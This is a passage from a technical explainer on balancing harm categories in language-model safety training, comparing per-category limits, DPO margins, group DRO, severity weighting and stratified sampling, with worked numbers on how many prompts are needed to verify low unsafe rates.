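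*Feasible Learning* (2025) sets a limit for every training example instead of every category, and takes about as much computation as ordinary training. It finds that examples with larger multipliers tend to be harder to fit. In safety data, a large multiplier could therefore indicate a neglected harm or a wrong label.

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) come closest to a separate limit for each harm category in *Cat-DPO*. They argue that most preference-based safety training reduces safety to a single number applied uniformly to every preference pair, and that the resulting model looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Cat-DPO treats each category as a separate constraint, with a safety margin that adapts during training.

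A common way to add a margin $m_g$ to the DPO loss shows what such a change can do:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)] - m_g\big)$$

If the model already prefers the safe answer, with the argument of $\sigma$ at 2, a margin of 2 raises the factor on the pair's gradient from 0.12 to 0.5, so the pair counts about four times as much. A margin has the largest relative effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, whereas a multiplier scales every pair in a category equally. As with the ordinary DPO loss, a developer would need to check that refusals aren't becoming less likely.

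Verifying a strict limit takes a large test, whatever the method. To show with 95% confidence that an unsafe rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 independent prompts, none of which gets an unsafe answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews some successors to Safe RLHF that replace the limit on average harm with one that has to hold with high confidence.

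### When a weapons failure counts 20 times as much

Setting a limit for each category forces the developer to consider severity, which group DRO leaves out. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts about weapons and 5% of prompts for insults. Insults are the worse category by unsafe rate, but weapons are worse if each weapons failure counts 20 times as much as an insult failure. The table shows one group DRO update with a step size of 10 and equal starting weights.

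| | Weapons | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 1% | 5% |
| New weight, using the rate | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Severity | 20 | 1 |
| Severity × rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| New weight, using severity × rate | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The developer could express the same judgement as limits of 0.25% for weapons and 5% for insults. Insults would then be at their limit and weapons at four times theirs. Confirming that weapons met its limit would take about 1,200 weapons prompts with no unsafe answers. Severity weights also magnify measurement noise. In a test with 100 prompts per category, wrongly flagging one weapons answer would change the weighted score as much as wrongly flagging 20 insult answers.

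The people responsible for the model's release have to choose the factor of 20, because it can't come from the training data. They need advice from specialists in each harm and, ideally, from people whom the failures would affect. Laws may set some of the limits. If nobody chooses the factor, the number of prompts or the scale of the loss will determine it by default. Such choices depend on the developer. *DT-Guard* describes politically sensitive content as a "deployment-critical" category, but another company might give that category no priority.

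They also need to agree on what the number measures. If requests for insults are 100 times as common as requests about weapons, insults cause 25 times as much total harm in this example, even with the factor of 20. A developer who wants to reduce total harm would put insults first, while one trying to prevent a single disaster would still put weapons first.

The developer may not need an exact figure. Any per-failure factor above 5 puts weapons first here, so people who disagree about whether it should be 10 or 100 can still agree on which category to fix. The training weight does depend on the figure, so the developer should test a few values.

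### Which method to use

| Situation | Sensible choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some categories simply have fewer examples | Stratified sampling, after trimming very large categories | It corrects the imbalance without a reference model or weight updates |
| A category has only a few dozen distinct prompts | Collect more prompts first | Every form of reweighting would repeat the same few |
| The developer can defend a maximum unsafe rate and has enough prompts to test it | A limit for each category | Training pressure can stop once a category is acceptable |
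| Harmless prompts already meet too many refusals | Limits on both unsafe answers and refusals | Each multiplier can counter the other |
| A category stays weak under equal sampling, and nobody can agree on a limit | Group DRO | It can give more weight to a category that is difficult rather than rare |
| The weak result comes from wrong labels or a biased judge | Correct those first | Both adaptive methods would add weight in response to the error |

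Stratified sampling is the sensible starting point for most safety sets. It may be all the developer needs if uneven coverage causes the weakness, as Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect. Its results also provide the baseline that an adaptive method has to beat.

Group DRO adds little computation to each step, so most of the extra work comes from the reference model, the held-out measurements and the tuning. To find out whether this work is worthwhile, a developer can train several models with each method on the same data, then compare unsafe rates and refusals of harmless prompts in every category. Suppose one group DRO run has an unsafe rate of 4% in the worst category, while repeated runs with stratified sampling range from 4% to 7%. That single run would not justify the extra work, but repeated group DRO runs that stay near 4% probably would if the other categories remain acceptable.
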